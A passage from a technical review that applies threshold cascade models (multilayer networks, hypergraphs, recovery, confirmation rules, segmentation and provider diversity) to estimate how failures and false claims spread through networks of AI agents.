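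$$1-q_2=(1-q_1)\,\frac{1-b_1(q_1)}{1-a_1(q_1)}\qquad\qquad \rho_0=1-\frac{(1-q_1)\,e^{q_2/2}}{1-a_1(q_1)}$$

A cascade stops at q<sub>1</sub> = 0.5% if the seed is 0.105% of the agents, at 0.75% if it is 0.122%, and at 1% if it is 0.117%. At q<sub>1</sub> = 2% the formula gives a negative seed, which means a cascade that gets this far keeps growing. The largest seed for which a cascade stops at a low q<sub>1</sub> is about 0.123%. If roughly 125 of the 100,000 agents fail at the same moment, nearly all the others follow, whereas the same 125 failing one at a time, with repairs in between, would bring down fewer than 400 others in total.

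The same method gives the critical size under other rules:

| Layers and response rule | Further failures per failure | Simultaneous failure needed for a cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Messages only, mean degree 10 | 0.10 | 1.2% |
| Messages and sparse hand-offs, OR | 0.73 | 0.12% |
| Two layers of mean degree 10, OR | 0.40 | 0.24% |
| Two layers of mean degree 10, equal weights | below 0.01 | 3.8% |
| Two layers of mean degree 10, AND | below 0.01 | 6.9% |

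A single agent's failure is harmless in every row. But the failure of a provider that serves 1% of the agents could start a cascade in either OR network, and the failure of one that serves 10% could start a cascade in any of the five networks. The cascade window is therefore a poor guide to the risk from shared infrastructure, because it assumes a vanishingly small seed.

These figures assume that the provider's customers are scattered at random. If they mostly belong to one company and talk mainly to one another, they put less pressure on agents elsewhere. The value of R is illustrative, since an agent whose contacts have stopped replying may wait for them.

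### Links that join whole groups

Hypergraph models describe shared services more naturally, because one link can join any number of nodes. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A simple model of global cascades on random hypergraphs*, use two thresholds. A group becomes active once a large enough share of its members is active, and a node becomes active once a large enough share of its groups is. For a vanishingly small seed, global cascades are possible when

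$$\frac{\sum_{k} k(k-1)\,v_k\,p_k}{\langle k\rangle}\;\cdot\;\frac{\sum_{m} m(m-1)\,u_m\,g_m}{\langle m\rangle}>1$$

Here p<sub>k</sub> is the share of nodes that belong to k groups, and g<sub>m</sub> is the share of groups with m members. The factor v<sub>k</sub> is 1 if one active group is enough to activate a node in k groups, and 0 otherwise. Similarly, u<sub>m</sub> is 1 if one active member is enough to activate a group of m members, and 0 otherwise. The first fraction counts the further groups a node reaches, and the second counts the further nodes a group reaches.

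For example, suppose both numbers follow Poisson distributions, with three members per group on average, a group threshold of 0.1 and a node threshold of 0.18. The second fraction is then 2.99, and global cascades are possible when nodes belong to between 0.33 and 8.0 groups on average. Because the two fractions multiply, making services harder to bring down protects the network as much as making agents more robust. Chen and colleagues found that this symmetry disappears with larger seeds.

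For AI agents, a group could be all the users of one tool server. The group threshold would then be the point at which so many agents malfunction or retry that the server overloads and fails for everyone. An outage that begins at the server would activate the group directly. Chen and colleagues start their cascades only from nodes, but the first step of a cascade that starts from a group is easy to calculate. If agents use four services on average and R = 0.18, about 63% of a server's users have no more than five services and fail as soon as the server does. An outage at a server with 1,000 users would therefore start the cascade with about 630 failed agents.

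In this model all nodes and groups update at the same time, whereas AI agents act at their own pace. In *An Approximate-Master-Equation Formulation of the Watts Threshold Model on Hypergraphs*, Keating, Goh and Porter (2025) let nodes and groups update at random times and reduced the problem to three equations. The equations described reasonably well the cascades simulated on records of contacts in a French primary school and of joint authorship in computer science. The simulations took their groups from these records, but the thresholds were not measured.

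A threshold model of AI agents would need both separate layers and links that join whole groups. *Spreading Dynamics on Higher-Order Networks* (2026) notes that researchers have done little systematic work on threshold models that combine the two.

### Agents that recover, retry and change links

In most threshold models an active node stays active, and *Dynamics of the threshold model on hypergraphs* (2022) makes this explicit for group links. But AI agents often recover. They restart after an outage, and they can drop a false claim when they see better evidence. If they recover faster than failures spread, a model without recovery overstates the cascade. Agents do not always correct themselves, however. According to *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), whether a cascade corrects itself depends on how strongly agents follow others compared with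 their own judgement.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, build correction into the model. An agent that receives a false claim may adopt it and pass it on, or reject it. An agent that has adopted the claim may later correct it, but may also lose the correction and become susceptible again. If all agents are alike and have k contacts each, one agent that spreads the claim leads to

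$$k\times(\text{exposure per contact})\times(\text{chance of adoption})$$

further agents that do so. Checking claims in advance lowers the chance of adoption, and correcting them quickly lowers the exposure. This is a model of single exposures, however, so it has no threshold.

An agent that retries, deciding afresh at each new exposure as Baumann and Starnini's agents did, behaves exactly as if it had drawn a fixed threshold at the start, from a distribution that depends on its number of contacts. Threshold theory can therefore describe such agents, provided someone has measured that distribution. Measuring it takes much more work when there are several layers. An agent with ten contacts in one layer can face 11 different numbers of active contacts, from 0 to 10, but an agent with ten contacts in each of four layers can face 14,641 combinations.

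Agents also change their links, for example by switching provider or by ignoring a peer that has made mistakes. This can isolate a failure or move extra load to a service that was working. *Spreading Dynamics on Higher-Order Networks* points out that fixed thresholds are hard to define when groups keep changing.

### Requiring confirmation

Designers can make cascades less likely by having agents wait for confirmation. In the mixtures that Lee and colleagues studied, however, a second layer blocked cascades only when most nodes waited for confirmation. Zhong and colleagues give a way to decide which agents should wait. They measure an agent's influence by its cascade centrality, the expected number of agents active at the end if that agent alone is active at the start.

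The random thresholds in the model make this measure easier to calculate. Each agent picks one neighbour at random in each layer. An OR agent counts as active if at least one of the chosen neighbours is active, and an AND agent only if all of them are. An agent's chance of being active at the end is the same as in the original model, so there is no need to simulate the cascade step by step.

For an agent in the middle of a long line, with the same links in both layers, the cascade centrality is 7 if every agent follows the OR rule and about 1.7 if every agent follows the AND rule. With one layer, it is 3. Each figure includes the agent itself.

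Zhong and colleagues also tested networks of 20 agents, varying the density of links and the share of agents that followed the OR rule, from none to all. They started each cascade by activating the first agent. With OR agents, cascade size rose mainly when fewer than half the possible links were present, and with AND agents mainly when more than half were. With every possible link present, all 20 agents became active, whatever rule they followed. In their model, requiring confirmation therefore raises the link density needed for large cascades but does not prevent them.

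In a group of six agents, the positions of the cautious agents, which used the AND rule, mattered. In a layer where agents could see ahead and to the side but poorly behind, the two agents at the front should be the first to switch to the AND rule as the penalty for false alarms rose. Each additional AND agent should be as far as possible from the others. Placing the cautious agents at random would lose some of the benefit of choosing their positions.

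AND agents also make the worst combinations of failures harder to find. If all agents follow the OR rule, each extra seed adds less to the expected cascade the more seeds there already are, so a tester can build a nearly worst-case set by repeatedly adding the most damaging agent. This no longer holds with AND agents, and failures that look harmless in separate tests can be dangerous together. In one example, adding agent 1 to a seed set containing only agent 3 raised the expected cascade by 1, but adding it to a set of agents 3 and 4 raised it by 1.44.

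### Removing links and separating channels

Brummitt and colleagues suggested removing sparse layers to control cascades. In the worked example, hand-offs make up under 5% of the links, but removing them raises the critical size of a hub failure from 0.12% of agents to 1.2%. How much this disrupts the agents' work depends on what they use the links for. If they use them to pass work to the only other agent that can do it, removing the links stops that work.

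Separating agents into isolated segments limits failures that start in one place. Nagaraj and Lee calculate that if each compromised agent would compromise two more, an outbreak reaches about 80% of a single large network, but only 8% if the agents are divided into ten equal segments. An attacker who enters every segment can still reach 80%, and if all ten segments use the same model, a fault in it can start failures in every segment at once.

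Cutting links can make agents less accurate, because they have fewer opinions to compare. Niu and colleagues worked out the conflict for 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time and take a majority vote with their neighbours. To be right 90% of the time, each agent needs at least 16 neighbours. If every contact adds a fixed exposure of 0.12, the outcome depends on how easily agents adopt a false claim:

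| Chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim | Contacts per agent that are both accurate and safe |
|---|---|
| One in six | 16 or more |
| One in three | 16 to 24 |
| Two in three | none |

If each agent divides a fixed amount of communication among its contacts, adding contacts does not make a false claim more likely to take hold. A designer could therefore limit the total number of messages each agent sends without reducing its number of contacts.

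The vote assumes agents make independent errors. If they share a model's mistakes, extra neighbours add less accuracy but still spread errors, so the range of safe designs shrinks. Niu and colleagues also ran a small experiment with six copies of the model grok-4.3. Increasing the number of contacts from two to five raised the average number of neighbours that accepted a false claim from 0.67 to 1.67. However, the model followed the stated reliability of each source in all 420 decisions, so the experiment tested the network more than the model's judgement.

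Harris and Topaz (2026), in *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades*, offer a stricter test, designed for human institutions. The failure of any n members cannot start a cascade if, for every member, the n strongest influences on it add up to less than its threshold. Under Watts's rule with R = 0.18, an agent passes the test for ten failures only if it has at least 56 neighbours. No realistic number of neighbours is enough when a hub failure disables thousands of agents. The test also shows a risk of coordination, because members who respond to each other strongly enough to work together may also fail together.

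### Spreading agents over providers

Using more providers makes each hub failure smaller. If all providers have equal shares, keeping any one outage below the network's critical size takes more than 800 providers in the network with sparse hand-offs and 82 in the message network alone. With two dense layers, it takes 27 for agents that pool evidence and 15 for AND agents. Provider diversity alone is therefore unlikely to be enough, but it could work combined with confirmation. Having more providers also makes outages more frequent.

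Backups can reduce the seed further. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that most application developers keep a backup ready with another provider. If nine in ten affected agents switch successfully, an outage at a provider with a 10% share disables only 1% of all agents. The agents that switch add load to the remaining providers, which need spare capacity. Agents switch only when they notice a fault, so backups protect against outages better than against plausible wrong answers.

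Using different providers does not guarantee independent failures either. Their models can share errors, and Nagaraj and Lee describe how agents that copy one another more when conditions are bad can suffer losses together, even if each runs a different model and faces separate shocks. To prevent this, a designer would have to limit how much agents respond to one another, which would make them somewhat less able to cooperate.
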